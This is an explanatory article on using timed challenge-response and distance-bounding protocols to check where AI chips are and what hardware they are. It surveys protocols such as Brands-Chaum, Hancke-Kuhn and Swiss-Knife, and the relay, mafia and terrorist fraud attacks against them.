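# Using response-time challenges to verify where and on what hardware AI computation runs

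## What a timed reply can and cannot show

In a response-time challenge, a verifier sends a remote computer an unpredictable value, the challenge, and measures how long the correct answer takes to come back. The prover is the device that must answer, or the owner who answers for it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a correct answer that arrives quickly cannot have come from far away. Under further assumptions about how fast different machines can calculate, the delay can also hint at the kind of hardware that produced the answer.

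The method is older than the interest in AI chips. In *Security of Distance-Bounding* (2017), Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues survey a large family of such tests for contactless payment and door-entry systems, where the reader must check that the card is in front of it rather than outside the building.

Demand for location checks on AI chips comes mainly from export control. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers get around the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, now relies on trade data, intelligence, industry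 tips and overseas inspections. Feldgoise expects location checks to give the bureau leads, by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and to make smuggling more expensive. He says it is unknowable how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The proposed Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory.

Governments that sign an agreement on AI would have a similar need. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states which suspect each other of breaking the rules will race ahead despite the agreement, and that checks built into the hardware could reassure them. Cloud customers have a more modest need. If a contract requires the provider to keep their data in one country, they want to confirm that it does. Most published schemes for locating computers by delay come from this setting, according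 to Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024). Those schemes are meant to catch a provider that moves data abroad to save money.

### The challenge and the key

Suppose the verifier always asked the same question at noon. A prover 1,000 km away by optical fibre, a distance a signal covers in 5 ms, could send its answer just under 5 ms before noon. The answer would arrive just after the verifier started its clock, making the prover seem very close. Avoine and colleagues explain that the reply must therefore depend on the challenge, so that the prover has to wait for the challenge before answering. The challenge must also be hard to guess. If the verifier draws 128 random bits, a prover that answers early has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of guessing the challenge correctly.

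Preparing in advance undermines a timed reply even more when the answer takes a long calculation. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, 2026) examines this problem for verifiable delay functions, calculations that take a fixed number of sequential steps but whose results anyone can check quickly. If the prover may choose the input, it can do the calculation ahead of time and later present the result as a fast answer. A timestamp from a trusted server does not help, because it records when the prover published the answer, not when the work began. Mixing a random value into the input prevents this if the value becomes public only when the clock starts. If the value leaks early, the prover can prepare in advance again.

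So far nothing ties the answer to a particular machine. Yesmukhanov and Tlessova prove that if two producers would generate accepted answers with the same probabilities, no examination of an answer can reveal which of them made it, because a test that receives identically distributed inputs gives identically distributed outputs. Identifying the producer therefore requires something that only that producer has.

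In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip stores a secret number called a device key and uses it to sign its reply. The signature is a value that only a holder of the key can compute, and a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, can check it. If the signature covers the fresh challenge, one recorded earlier is useless. But the signature identifies the chip only if the key has stayed inside it. If the owner can read the key out and load it onto another chip, that chip can answer from wherever it is.

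### From time to distance

Let $T$ be the round-trip time, from sending the challenge to receiving the reply, and let $p$ be the time the prover spends computing its answer. Call the straight-line distance between the two parties $d$ and the fastest speed at which a signal could travel between them $v$. The signals cover at least $2d$, there and back, and that takes at least $2d/v$. So $T \ge 2d/v + p$, and therefore

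$$d \le \frac{v\,(T-p)}{2}.$$

Avoine and colleagues give the same expression with an equals sign, as an estimate of the distance. It becomes an upper limit once one allows for cables that bend and equipment that adds delay of its own. Only the verifier's clock enters the formula, which matters because a dishonest prover could falsify any time it reported itself. (The formula in the IAPS report has no division by two, because it starts from the one-way time. Anyone who puts a round-trip time into it will get twice the distance.)

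Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, so it covers 2,000 km in 10 ms. If a round trip takes 10 ms and the prover computes its answer in negligible time, the prover is at most 1,000 km away. At the vacuum speed of about 300,000 km per second, the limit is 1,500 km.

The two figures rest on different assumptions. The 1,000 km limit holds only if the signals travelled through fibre, and a radio or laser link through air or space would be faster. No signal can exceed the 1,500 km limit. IAPS points out that ordinary internet connections are often too slow to satisfy the stricter assumption, so a verifier would fail to confirm many chips that are in fact close by. Based on a moderate amount of experimenting with real delays, it guesses that this could happen in more than half of cases.

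A verifier has to set a time limit looser than the physical minimum, so that honest provers can meet it even when conditions are poor. When conditions are good, they have time to spare, called timing slack, which a cheating prover could use to answer from further away. Each millisecond of slack allows about 100 km of extra distance by fibre. If the verifier accepts any reply under 10 ms and an honest chip at the declared site would answer in 4 ms, a chip up to about 600 km further away by fibre could also pass. Over short distances in air, each nanosecond of slack allows about 15 cm. Avoine and colleagues put the error from one nanosecond at about 30 cm, which is the length of the round-trip path and so twice the distance.

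The verifier usually cannot observe the processing time $p$ and has to assume a value. Subtracting nothing is safe but gives a looser limit. Subtracting too much makes the limit wrong. If the verifier allows 4 ms for a computation that the prover finishes in 1 ms, the prover may be 300 km further away by fibre than the calculated limit. Designers of short-range systems therefore want the timed part of the reply to be a trivial operation whose duration hardly varies. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a smart card that needs 100 ms for a cryptographic calculation. A variation of only 0.1% is 0.1 ms, which corresponds to 15 km in the formula. (Their survey prints 30,000 km, apparently a slip for 30,000 m of path.) That error is far too large for a door lock, but it may not matter to a regulator who wants to know which country a chip is in.

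A fast reply rules out distant places, but a slow one may still come from nearby, because traffic can take a detour or wait in a queue, and the prover can always delay the reply on purpose. IAPS reports that the average round trip takes about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is some nine times as far from Seoul. For a 356 ms round trip, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km through fibre. No two places on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes longer than 200 ms does not rule out any location.

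How a verifier should treat a slow reply is a policy question. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as possibly being in a forbidden country whenever the measurements cannot exclude it. This would remove the benefit of deliberately delaying a reply, but it would also burden honest owners with poor connections.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Suppose a company declares that one of its chips is in a data centre in Tokyo, that it is the one with a certain serial number, that it is running one approved program that keeps it fully busy, and that last month it trained a certain model on certain data. These are four separate claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false, although people often speak of "verifying" such a declaration as if it were a single claim.

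Response times most directly support the claim that a device is near a place. If a reply depended on a fresh challenge and came back in time, whatever produced it was within the distance limit. This holds only if the verifier knows where its own server is, can trust that server's clock, and has assumed a signal speed that the prover cannot exceed.

The evidence that the device is **a particular chip** comes from the device key, and speed is a poor substitute for it. On the Apple M4 computer that Yesmukhanov and Tlessova tested, a delay function of one million steps took about 7 seconds. If a correct answer to a challenge nobody could foresee came back after 3 seconds, the verifier would know that this computer running this software had not produced it, but not which faster machine had. The paper states explicitly that an accepted answer does not identify anyone, and that the prover could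 have passed the work to someone else. Measured speed can therefore exclude a class of machines only if the verifier has a sound figure for the fastest machine in that class. The paper warns that a laptop benchmark does not justify such a figure for GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) or for purpose-built chips.

Whether a chip is **running particular code** and whether it is **fully occupied** are separate questions about its present state. Evidence about which software a device runs normally comes from attestation, in which the device sends a remote party a signed statement about itself. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that attestation tools can verify where a workload came from and that it is isolated from others, but do not reveal how it uses the chip. The paper therefore studies timed puzzles large enough to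 compete with other work on a GPU, so that a second job delays the reply. It presents the results as "heuristic indicators of usage", not as proofs. This caution seems right, since the paper acknowledges that an unexpected response time could mean an underused chip, an outsourced puzzle or some other misbehaviour. The results also cover only the time spent on the puzzle, and the chip may do anything afterwards.

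A prompt reply today is almost no evidence that the chip **performed a declared computation** earlier, because a correct answer confirms only that work was done on the puzzle. To check last month's training run, a verifier needs records of that run and a way to test them, such as recomputation, which means repeating all or a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat verifying training and verifying location as separate mechanisms with separate weaknesses. Recomputation does not verify location or hardware, since the results can match perfectly even if the original work ran on an undeclared chip in another country.

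### How hard the prover will try

How much slack and which ways of storing keys are acceptable depends on who might exploit them. IAPS uses three classes of adversary from earlier work by Aarne, Fist and Withers.

A *minimally adversarial* prover spends little on cheating and is very keen to avoid being caught. The report's example is a US technology company under domestic regulation, and a cloud provider that quietly moves data abroad also fits fairly well. A *covertly adversarial* prover, such as an international shell company that buys chips for someone else, spends substantial sums but still wants to stay hidden. An *openly adversarial* prover, such as a rogue state or its intelligence service, spends very heavily and does not mind being caught. IAPS places treaty verification and the harder cases of export control in this last class, and says these cases require provably secure hardware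 or software.

The last two classes differ partly in money, but more in how much a suspicious result harms the prover. A shell company has to produce plausible response times every time, because one odd measurement may bring an inspector. A state that already expects suspicion loses little from an odd measurement unless somebody can respond by, say, cutting off supplies or disabling the chip. IAPS concedes that even the best delay-based methods will not reliably locate chips held by either kind of prover in every case. It still expects an imperfect check to deter the minimally adversarial and probably the covertly adversarial, and to raise costs for the rest. IAPS supports this judgement about incentives by comparison with spam filters and does not test it on any actual smuggler.

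## How distance-bounding protocols work

A verifier facing a prover who will spend heavily to cheat wants a test with a known failure rate, and distance-bounding protocols come closest to providing one. They use round-trip times to set an upper limit on the distance to a prover who holds a particular key, and cryptographers can calculate the odds that an attacker will pass by guessing. Their designers mostly intended them for smart cards, door locks and car keys, which use a direct radio link over centimetres or metres.

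Nearly all of these protocols follow the same three-phase outline, which *Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats* (Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade) describes before comparing 42 designs from 1993 to 2015. First, the two parties exchange random values and prepare some secret data. Then, in the only timed phase, the verifier sends a rapid series of tiny challenges and measures how long each reply takes. Finally, the verifier checks the replies and the times, and in many designs a signature as well.

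### Brands and Chaum: commit, exchange, sign

The first such protocol appeared in Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, a paper from the Eurocrypt conference of 1993. They were thinking of cash machines. The customer's smart card would act as the verifier and check that the genuine machine was close by. The version that guards against a dishonest prover works like this:

1. The prover picks $n$ random bits $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and sends the verifier a commitment to them. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the verifier cannot read the bits yet, and the prover can no longer change them.
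2. The verifier sends one random challenge bit $c_i$ and starts its timer.
3. The prover immediately returns $r_i = m_i \oplus c_i$. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier stops the timer, and the two parties repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have used all $n$ bits.
4. The prover opens the commitment, which reveals the $m_i$, and signs the list of all the challenges it received and the replies it sent.
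5. The verifier accepts if the opened bits match the commitment, every reply is correct, every round-trip time is within the limit and the signature is valid.

If the prover has committed to 1011 and the verifier sends 0110, for example, the replies are 1101.

The commitment is meant to stop a distant, dishonest prover from cheating by replying before the challenge arrives. Without it, the prover could send any bit early, wait to see $c_i$, and then claim whichever value of $m_i$ makes the reply correct. A prover that has committed to $m_i$ must guess $c_i$ to reply early, and it guesses right half the time.

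The signature protects against an outsider who sits between the verifier and an honest prover far away. The outsider can run the timed phase with the prover ahead of time, using its own challenges, and work out every $m_i$ from the replies. It can then answer the verifier's real challenges correctly and on time. But the prover signs the challenges the outsider sent, so the signature fails unless those all match the verifier's. The outsider could instead wait for the real challenges and guess the replies. Avoine and colleagues put the chance of success at $(1/2)^n$ for either approach, and also for a dishonest prover acting alone.

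No protocol of this kind can improve on that figure with one-bit messages. Boureanu and Vaudenay proved this in *Optimal Proximity Proofs* (2014) by showing that an attacker can always guess either the challenge or the reply, whatever the rest of the protocol does. Later designs therefore had to improve on Brands and Chaum's protocol in other ways, by needing less computation, tolerating radio noise, or stopping a dishonest prover who has an accomplice near the verifier.

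### Keeping the timed step small

Brands and Chaum put the commitment and the signature outside the timed phase. While the timer runs, the prover only XORs each challenge with a stored bit, which takes a few logic gates. Signing each challenge during the timed phase would be simpler, but a smart card's signing time varies too much for that.

Before the prover can use the challenge bit, its radio must decode the incoming signal as 0 or 1. *Realization of RF Distance Bounding* (Rasmussen and Čapkun, 2010) reports that this typically takes 50 nanoseconds or more, and cites an estimate of about 170 nanoseconds for the whole conversion from radio signal to bit and back. If the verifier allows 50 nanoseconds, a dishonest prover with faster electronics can appear up to 7.5 m closer than it is. If the verifier allows 170 nanoseconds, the prover can appear up to about 25 m closer.

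Rasmussen and Čapkun built a prover that replies without first interpreting the challenge. It reflects the incoming signal back on one of two other radio channels, chosen according to its own secret bit. The verifier receives its challenge back and learns the prover's bit from the channel used. An ordinary radio in the prover decodes the challenges outside the timed circuit so that the prover can sign them at the end. The reflecting circuit uses only analogue components and responds in under 1 nanosecond, so a prover with faster electronics could appear only about 15 cm closer than it is.

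### Hancke and Kuhn: two registers

A contactless card with no battery has little computing power. It may need several milliseconds for a cryptographic calculation, and it usually takes its clock signal from the reader, which may belong to an attacker. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) describes a scheme for such devices that needs neither a commitment nor a final signature.

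The verifier and the prover share a secret key $K$. Each sends the other a nonce, a value that it will never use again, and both then calculate

$$R^0 \,\|\, R^1 = h(K, N_V, N_P).$$

Here $N_V$ and $N_P$ are the two nonces, and $h$ is a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The output has $2n$ bits. The first $n$ go into register $R^0$ and the rest into register $R^1$. In round $i$ the verifier sends a random bit $c_i$. The prover returns the $i$-th bit of $R^0$ if $c_i$ is 0, or of $R^1$ if $c_i$ is 1, and immediately deletes the $i$-th bit of the other register. The verifier has the same two registers, so it can check each reply.

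The first four rounds of Hancke and Kuhn's own example go as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register $R^0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Register $R^1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The deletion matters because anyone who obtained both registers could answer every challenge. An outsider might try to get them by running the protocol with the prover twice, using opposite challenges in the second run. The prover's nonce prevents this because the second run produces new registers. Hancke and Kuhn allow designers to leave out that nonce if the card can detect a reader that drives its clock at twice the normal speed, because without that speedup two runs would not fit into the time available.

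An outsider can still query the honest prover once, before the verifier's challenges arrive. Suppose it sends a guess $c'_i$ in each round. Half the time the guess equals the verifier's later challenge, and the outsider already holds the correct reply. The other half of the time it has obtained the wrong register's bit, and the prover has deleted the right one. The outsider then has to guess the reply, and is right in half of those cases. Its chance in each round is

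$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34.$$

In Brands and Chaum's protocol, a wrong guess invalidates the signature, so the whole attempt fails. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol has no closing message that records which challenges the prover received, so a wrong guess hurts the outsider's chances much less. A dishonest prover acting alone also succeeds with probability 3/4 in each round. It knows both registers, which agree in about half of the rounds, so it can safely reply early in those rounds and has to guess in the rest.

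The difference between a 3/4 and a 1/2 chance per round compounds over many rounds. With 32 rounds, the attacker's chance of success is $(3/4)^{32}$, or about 1 in 10,000, against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, and $(1/2)^{32}$, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, against Brands and Chaum's. Hancke and Kuhn say that their protocol needs "about twice as many" rounds for the same security. The ratio is closer to 2.4, so their protocol needs 78 rounds to match 32 rounds of Brands and Chaum's.

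An attacker's success rate of 1 in 10,000 may be low enough, because the attacker has to test every guess in a live session with the verifier. Boureanu and Vaudenay consider a rate between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million low enough for attacks of this sort.

### When bits go wrong

These calculations assume that every bit arrives intact. Very short radio pulses are sensitive to noise, and the timed phase leaves no time for the usual error correction. If noise corrupts 5% of rounds, an honest prover gets all 32 right only 19% of the time, so a verifier that required 32 correct answers would reject about four in five honest provers.

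Hancke and Kuhn therefore let the verifier accept if at least $k$ of the $n$ replies are correct. An attacker who succeeds in each round with probability 3/4 then passes with probability

$$p_{\text{accept}} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\tfrac34\right)^{i} \left(\tfrac14\right)^{n-i},$$

while an honest prover, with a chance $\varepsilon$ of an error in each round, fails with probability

$$p_{\text{reject}} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} (1-\varepsilon)^{i}\, \varepsilon^{\,n-i}.$$

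Lowering $k$ reduces the second probability and raises the first. The table applies the formulas to 32 rounds with 5% noise. Its last column uses 1/2 instead of 3/4, to represent a protocol that tolerates errors but limits the attacker to a 1/2 chance of success in each round.

| Errors allowed | Honest provers rejected | Attacker passes, 3/4 per round | Attacker passes, 1/2 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
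| 0 | 81% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 3 | 7% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 780,000 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 18,000 |

If the verifier tolerates five errors in 32 rounds, it rarely rejects an honest prover because of noise, but it accepts an attacker on Hancke and Kuhn's protocol about 15% of the time. An honest prover gets about 95% of replies right and the attacker about 75%, so telling them apart reliably takes more than 32 rounds. Boureanu and Vaudenay calculated how many rounds are needed at the same 5% noise if the verifier wants to reject at most 1% of honest provers and accept an attacker at most about once in 1,000 attempts. If the attacker has a 3/4 chance of succeeding in each round, the verifier needs 84 rounds, compared with 25 on a noiseless channel. If the chance is 1/2, it needs 24 rounds with noise and 10 without.

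An error tolerance stated as a percentage is of little use without the number of rounds. *Privacy-Preserving and Secure Spectrum Sharing for Database-Driven Cognitive Radio Networks* (2026), which applies distance bounding to devices that must prove they are near a mobile-phone base station, reports that distance fraud has a negligible chance of success if the tolerance is 10% or lower. Allowing three errors in 32 rounds is within that limit, but the attacker in the table's third column still passes once in 40 attempts.

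Brands and Chaum's protocol in its original form cannot allow for bit errors, because one flipped bit makes the signed list differ from the verifier's. Hancke and Kuhn point out that to fix this, the prover would have to send back all the bits it actually received and sent, over a slower, error-free channel. On a noisy link, this removes much of the protocol's advantage of needing fewer rounds.

### The Swiss-Knife protocol and designs with proofs

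Kim, Avoine and others published the Swiss-Knife protocol in 2008 to combine the strengths of both approaches. It keeps the two registers, so the timed step is still a lookup. After the timed rounds, the prover uses its key to calculate a short authentication code covering the challenges it received, and sends that code to the verifier. As in Brands and Chaum's protocol, this exposes an outsider who queried the prover early with wrong guesses, and the outsider's chance of success per round falls back to 1/2. The prover has to do another cryptographic calculation and send another message without errors. The protocol also lets the prover check the verifier's identity, and it ties the registers to the long-term key to discourage the prover from helping an accomplice.

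Avoine and Tchamkerten (2009) found another way to bring an outsider's chance close to 1/2. They replaced the two registers with a tree of possible replies, in which the correct answer depends on earlier challenges as well as the current one. The tree takes up memory, which is scarce on a cheap card.

For most of these designs, the published security figures are the success rates of the best attacks then known. Boureanu and Vaudenay report that the security arguments for several of them, including Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and Swiss-Knife, were incorrect. Researchers constructed versions that met all the designers' stated assumptions but were trivially insecure because of the function $h$. Brelurut and colleagues explain that a function can satisfy the standard definition of pseudorandomness and still produce two identical registers for one special nonce. A dishonest prover who picks that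 nonce knows every reply in advance and always passes. This does not break a system that uses a sound, well-known function for $h$, but it shows that assuming $h$ is pseudorandom is not enough to prove the protocol secure.

Boureanu and Vaudenay counted only two earlier protocols with proofs that covered distance fraud (a prover cheating alone), mafia fraud (an outsider exploiting an honest prover) and terrorist fraud (a prover with a nearby accomplice). These were SKI, by Boureanu, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay, and FO, by Fischlin and Onete. The 2014 paper added a family of three, DB1 to DB3. The table gives the number of rounds each protocol needs under the conditions described above (5% noise, at most 1% of honest provers rejected, and an attack success rate of about 1 in 1,000).

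| Protocol | Distance fraud | Mafia fraud | Terrorist fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKI | 84 | 48 | 181 |
| FO | 84 | 84 | not comparable |
| DB1, challenges with three values | 14 | 14 | 54 |
| DB1, challenges with four values | 12 | 12 | 91 |
| DB2, one-bit challenges | 69 | 24 | 79 |
| DB3, one-bit challenges | 24 | 24 | no protection |

DB1 needs few rounds because its challenges and replies can take three or four values, so a guess succeeds only a third or a quarter of the time. But the receiver then has to distinguish more signals in the same few nanoseconds, which would probably cause more errors. The comparison assumes 5% noise for every protocol, so it may understate how many rounds DB1 needs. DB3 needs few rounds with ordinary bits, but a prover can give an accomplice everything needed to pass. DB2 also uses ordinary bits and protects against accomplices, but needs many more rounds.

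The proofs for DB1 and DB2 also require a stronger assumption about the pseudorandom function, because the replies depend on the long-term key directly as well as through the function. Boureanu and Vaudenay left building the protocols for future work.

### Payment cards and car keys

*Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) calls Hancke and Kuhn's protocol one of the canonical distance-bounding designs and lists contactless payments, car keys and door-entry cards among the systems that relay attacks threaten. The checks specified by the payment industry are much coarser than the research protocols.

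Contactless cards follow a standard called EMV (Europay, Mastercard and Visa). Mastercard's version contains a Relay Resistance Protocol, in which the shop's reader sends the card a nonce and measures how long the card takes to return its own. The card supplies the time limits and later signs the nonces together with the timing data. If the reply is too slow, the reader tries again, and after three failures it rejects the payment. According to Chothia, Boureanu and Chen (2019), the main idea came from an academic proposal called PaySafe.

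The protocol has been in the specifications since 2016, but Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV relay protection*, knew of no commercial reader or customer's card that used it. Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write that it still seems to be unavailable, but this adds little new evidence because they cite earlier research, apparently the 2022 paper. They also describe kernel 8, a newer version of the contactless standard that should eventually replace the card companies' separate versions.

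A payment reader measures time in milliseconds, and one millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 150 km through air, so the reader cannot show that a card is within 10 cm. It can, however, detect the extra delay from equipment that relays the messages. *Applying recent secure element relay attack scenarios to the real world* (2012) found that a reader took about 30 ms to access a phone's payment chip directly, and that a relay over the internet added at least 150 ms. At the time, EMV set a target of 500 ms for the whole transaction but did not require terminals to stop slower ones, so even a relayed transaction this slow could go through.

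Relays have become faster since then, and the normal variation in honest cards' response times now matters. Radu and colleagues timed a test card that supported Mastercard's protocol and a range of ordinary cards, and found that response times changed noticeably with the card's distance from the reader. The test card's times varied enough to make a relay possible, because the reader could not reliably distinguish a relayed card in the best position from an honest one in the worst. Customers could hold their cards in one fixed position, but Radu and colleagues did not consider this a usable solution.

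Visa's proposed protection relies on low-level data from the card that an attacker supposedly cannot forge, and involves no timing by the reader. Radu and colleagues showed that a modified smartphone could forge this data.

They found that response times were much steadier for messages in ISO 14443, the lower-level standard for the radio link between card and reader, because the card does less processing before answering. Their protocol, L1RP, moves the timed exchange of nonces to that level. They checked its design with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, and ran the timed exchange on test hardware. According to an undated project page, *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, Mastercard and EMVCo, the consortium behind the EMV standard, have accepted L1RP, and its integration into ISO 14443 is under way.

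Even then, the radio channel would limit how precisely distance could be bounded. Hancke and Kuhn estimate a channel's distance resolution as the speed of light divided by its bandwidth, which gives about 1 km for the roughly 300 kHz of ISO 14443. They recommend ultra-wideband radio, which spreads very short pulses over a wide range of frequencies, and cite resolutions of 30 cm or better for it. Some recent car keys and phones use ultra-wideband, under the IEEE 802.15.4z standard, to measure their distance from the car. This lets the car check that a key is within a few metres, which a payment terminal cannot do for a card.

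### From radio pulses to network packets

A program that receives messages over a network cannot measure exactly when a single bit arrives. Hancke and Kuhn explain that before a message reaches the program, lower network layers have synchronised signals, avoided collisions, decoded symbols, checked for errors and perhaps requested a retransmission, which makes the arrival time imprecise. A distance limit in metres needs timing much finer than a microsecond. Router queues on the internet can add milliseconds, so a prover would gain nothing from a one-nanosecond circuit.

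Packets also violate the rules that Clulow and colleagues drew up in 2006 for the timed channel, which Avoine and colleagues summarise. The signal should travel at close to the speed of light, because a cheat could otherwise overtake it. A radio relay easily beats a check that uses sound, for instance, and to a lesser degree a straight radio link can beat a winding fibre. Each message should also consist of a single short symbol with no header or checksum. An honest prover waits for the whole message, whereas a dishonest one can start preparing its answer as soon as the important part has arrived. (Avoine and colleagues note a growing opinion that even radio systems cannot fully satisfy these rules, and suggest treating them as a guide to possible threats.)

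How much this matters depends on the distance being checked. A 1,500-byte packet takes 12 microseconds to send at one gigabit per second. A prover who could save all of that time would appear about 1.2 km closer by fibre. That error would make the check useless for a door lock, but it would hardly affect a check of which country a computer is in.

At that scale, many features of the radio protocols become unnecessary. Those protocols need dozens of rounds because an attacker guesses a single bit correctly half the time. A packet can hold a challenge too long to guess, so one correct and prompt reply is enough to limit the distance. A verifier may still send many challenges, hoping that at least one will travel when network traffic is light. The protocol also doesn't need to allow for errors, since checksums catch corrupted bits and the verifier can replace a lost packet with a new challenge.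 The prover can sign its reply while the timer runs, if signing takes little time compared with the travel time.

A verifier cannot measure distance to within metres over a network. Hancke and Kuhn suggested adding single-bit exchanges to services that time whole packets, which would improve their security and resolution, but this requires control of the physical link between the two parties. The payment industry has the same difficulty. The bank has the most reason to distrust a distant card, but Chothia and colleagues judge distance bounding between bank and card impractical because the infrastructure between them is complex. The card reader in the shop does the timing instead, and the bank has to trust it.

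## Relay, mafia and terrorist fraud

A protocol that prevents one kind of attack can fail completely against another, so designers check each one against a list of named attacks. The attacks differ in whether the prover is honest, who holds the key and who is near the verifier.

The simplest attack is the relay attack, in which someone forwards messages unchanged between a verifier and a distant prover so that the prover seems near. The mathematician John Conway described the idea in 1976 with a chess puzzle. A girl who cannot play chess challenges two grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other. The grandmasters are playing each other, so she either wins one game or draws both. Avoine and colleagues point out that encryption and signatures do not help against a relay, because every forwarded message is genuine and the attacker does not need to understand any of them.

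*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, by Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio (Crypto 1987), used the same idea to attack an identification scheme in which people prove that they know a secret without revealing it. Adi Shamir, one of the scheme's inventors, had said that it would be secure even if someone used it a million times in a Mafia-owned shop. The shop never learns the customer's secret, but it can pass the customer's live answers to a verifier somewhere else. *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols*, by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, traces the name "mafia fraud" to Shamir's remark. It also attributes terrorist fraud to the 1987 paper, whereas the 2017 survey credits a follow-up by Bengio, Brassard and colleagues. Vaudenay's *On Modeling Terrorist Frauds* (2013) cites a 1988 conference paper by Desmedt alone, and calls the terminology "quite unfortunate".

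| Attack | Prover whose key is used | Who is near the verifier | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain relay | Far away, honest or not | A forwarding device with no key | A time limit too tight for the detour |
| Distance fraud | Far away, dishonest, acting alone | Nobody involved | Replies that depend on an unpredictable challenge |
| Mafia fraud | Far away, honest | An outsider with no key | The time limit, plus replies that nobody can collect in advance |
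| Terrorist fraud | Far away, dishonest | An accomplice without the long-term key | Replies that together would reveal the key |
| Distance hijacking | Far away, dishonest | An honest prover with a different key | A link between each timed reply and the prover who gave it |

In an example from the framework by Avoine and colleagues, a person under house arrest commits distance fraud by making an ankle bracelet seem to be at home. If a friend at home helps, it is terrorist fraud. In their example of mafia fraud, an accomplice scans the lockers at a swimming pool for a contactless bank card while the attacker pays in a shop using the card's relayed answers. Loose time limits make such relays easy. ISO 14443 lets a contactless card extend the reader's waiting time to as much as 4.9 seconds, long enough for a relay over thousands of kilometres.

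In mafia fraud, the outsider may simply relay an honest prover's replies, but may also question the prover early or guess some replies. A tight time limit alone is therefore not enough, which is why Brands and Chaum added the closing signature.

No distance-bounding protocol can rule out a go-between when the genuine prover is nearby. The framework's example is the radio system that air forces use to tell friend from foe. An enemy aircraft may pass as a friend if a friendly aircraft is also in the detection zone.

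### Making help give the key away

Hancke and Kuhn's protocol does not stop terrorist fraud. The distant prover can calculate both registers for one session and send them to an accomplice beside the verifier. The accomplice can then answer every challenge correctly and on time. Because the registers come from a pseudorandom function, the accomplice cannot use them to learn anything about the long-term key or to answer challenges in the next session.

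Brands and Chaum had left this fraud as an open problem. Bussard and Bagga (2004), in *Distance-bounding proof of knowledge protocols to avoid terrorist fraud attacks*, extended their protocol to deal with it. The idea, which many later designs share, is to build the long-term key into the possible replies, so that anyone who knows both answers to every challenge can work out the key. The simplest version keeps Hancke and Kuhn's first register and calculates the second from it:

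$$R^1 = R^0 \oplus K.$$

If the key $K$ is 1011 and $R^0$ is 0110, then $R^1$ is 1101. Either register alone looks random, but $R^0 \oplus R^1$ gives 1011, the key. The accomplice cannot predict which register the verifier will query, and so needs both to be sure of passing. With only one, the accomplice has a 3/4 chance of passing each round.

This defence is meant to deter the fraud but does not prevent it. An accomplice who receives the prover's help can reuse it to impersonate the prover indefinitely, which the prover may not want. That risk does not deter a thief using a stolen card or an owner who controls both devices. A protocol cannot distinguish two devices that hold the same key, so once the accomplice has the key, the verifier is right to conclude that a holder of the key is nearby.

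Several protocols built on this idea let attackers recover the key. Kim, Avoine and others pointed out this flaw in the simple version above when they introduced the Swiss-Knife protocol. An outsider who tampers with one challenge and then learns whether the verifier accepted can deduce both of an honest prover's possible answers for that round, and hence one bit of the key. Repeating this reveals the whole key. Swiss-Knife prevents the attack by checking a code over the challenges before the verifier announces its decision. The survey by Avoine and colleagues omits three later protocols because other researchers had found ways to recover their keys. One of them, Hitomi, was meant to improve on Swiss-Knife.

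Tolerating radio noise created another weakness. Gerhard Hancke observed in 2012 that a dishonest prover can give the accomplice slightly corrupted registers. The accomplice still passes because the verifier accepts a few wrong replies, but combining the registers now yields a key with some wrong bits, which can't be used to calculate the registers of a later session. Suppose a protocol has 128 rounds and a 128-bit key, and the verifier tolerates 12 errors. If the prover corrupts 12 positions, the accomplice always passes and has about 26 quadrillion possible keys to search. A well-equipped accomplice could search that many, but doubling the number of rounds, key bits and errors would make the search infeasible.

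### The dispute over a definition

Cryptographers roughly agree that a protocol resists terrorist fraud if a prover cannot help an accomplice once without also helping it in future, but they disagree about how to define this precisely. Vaudenay explains that the property is unusually hard to test. For most kinds of security, one working attack is enough to show that a protocol fails, but here a critic must also prove that the prover's help was useless to the accomplice afterwards. This is because the protocol may have forced the prover to give away its key in order to help.

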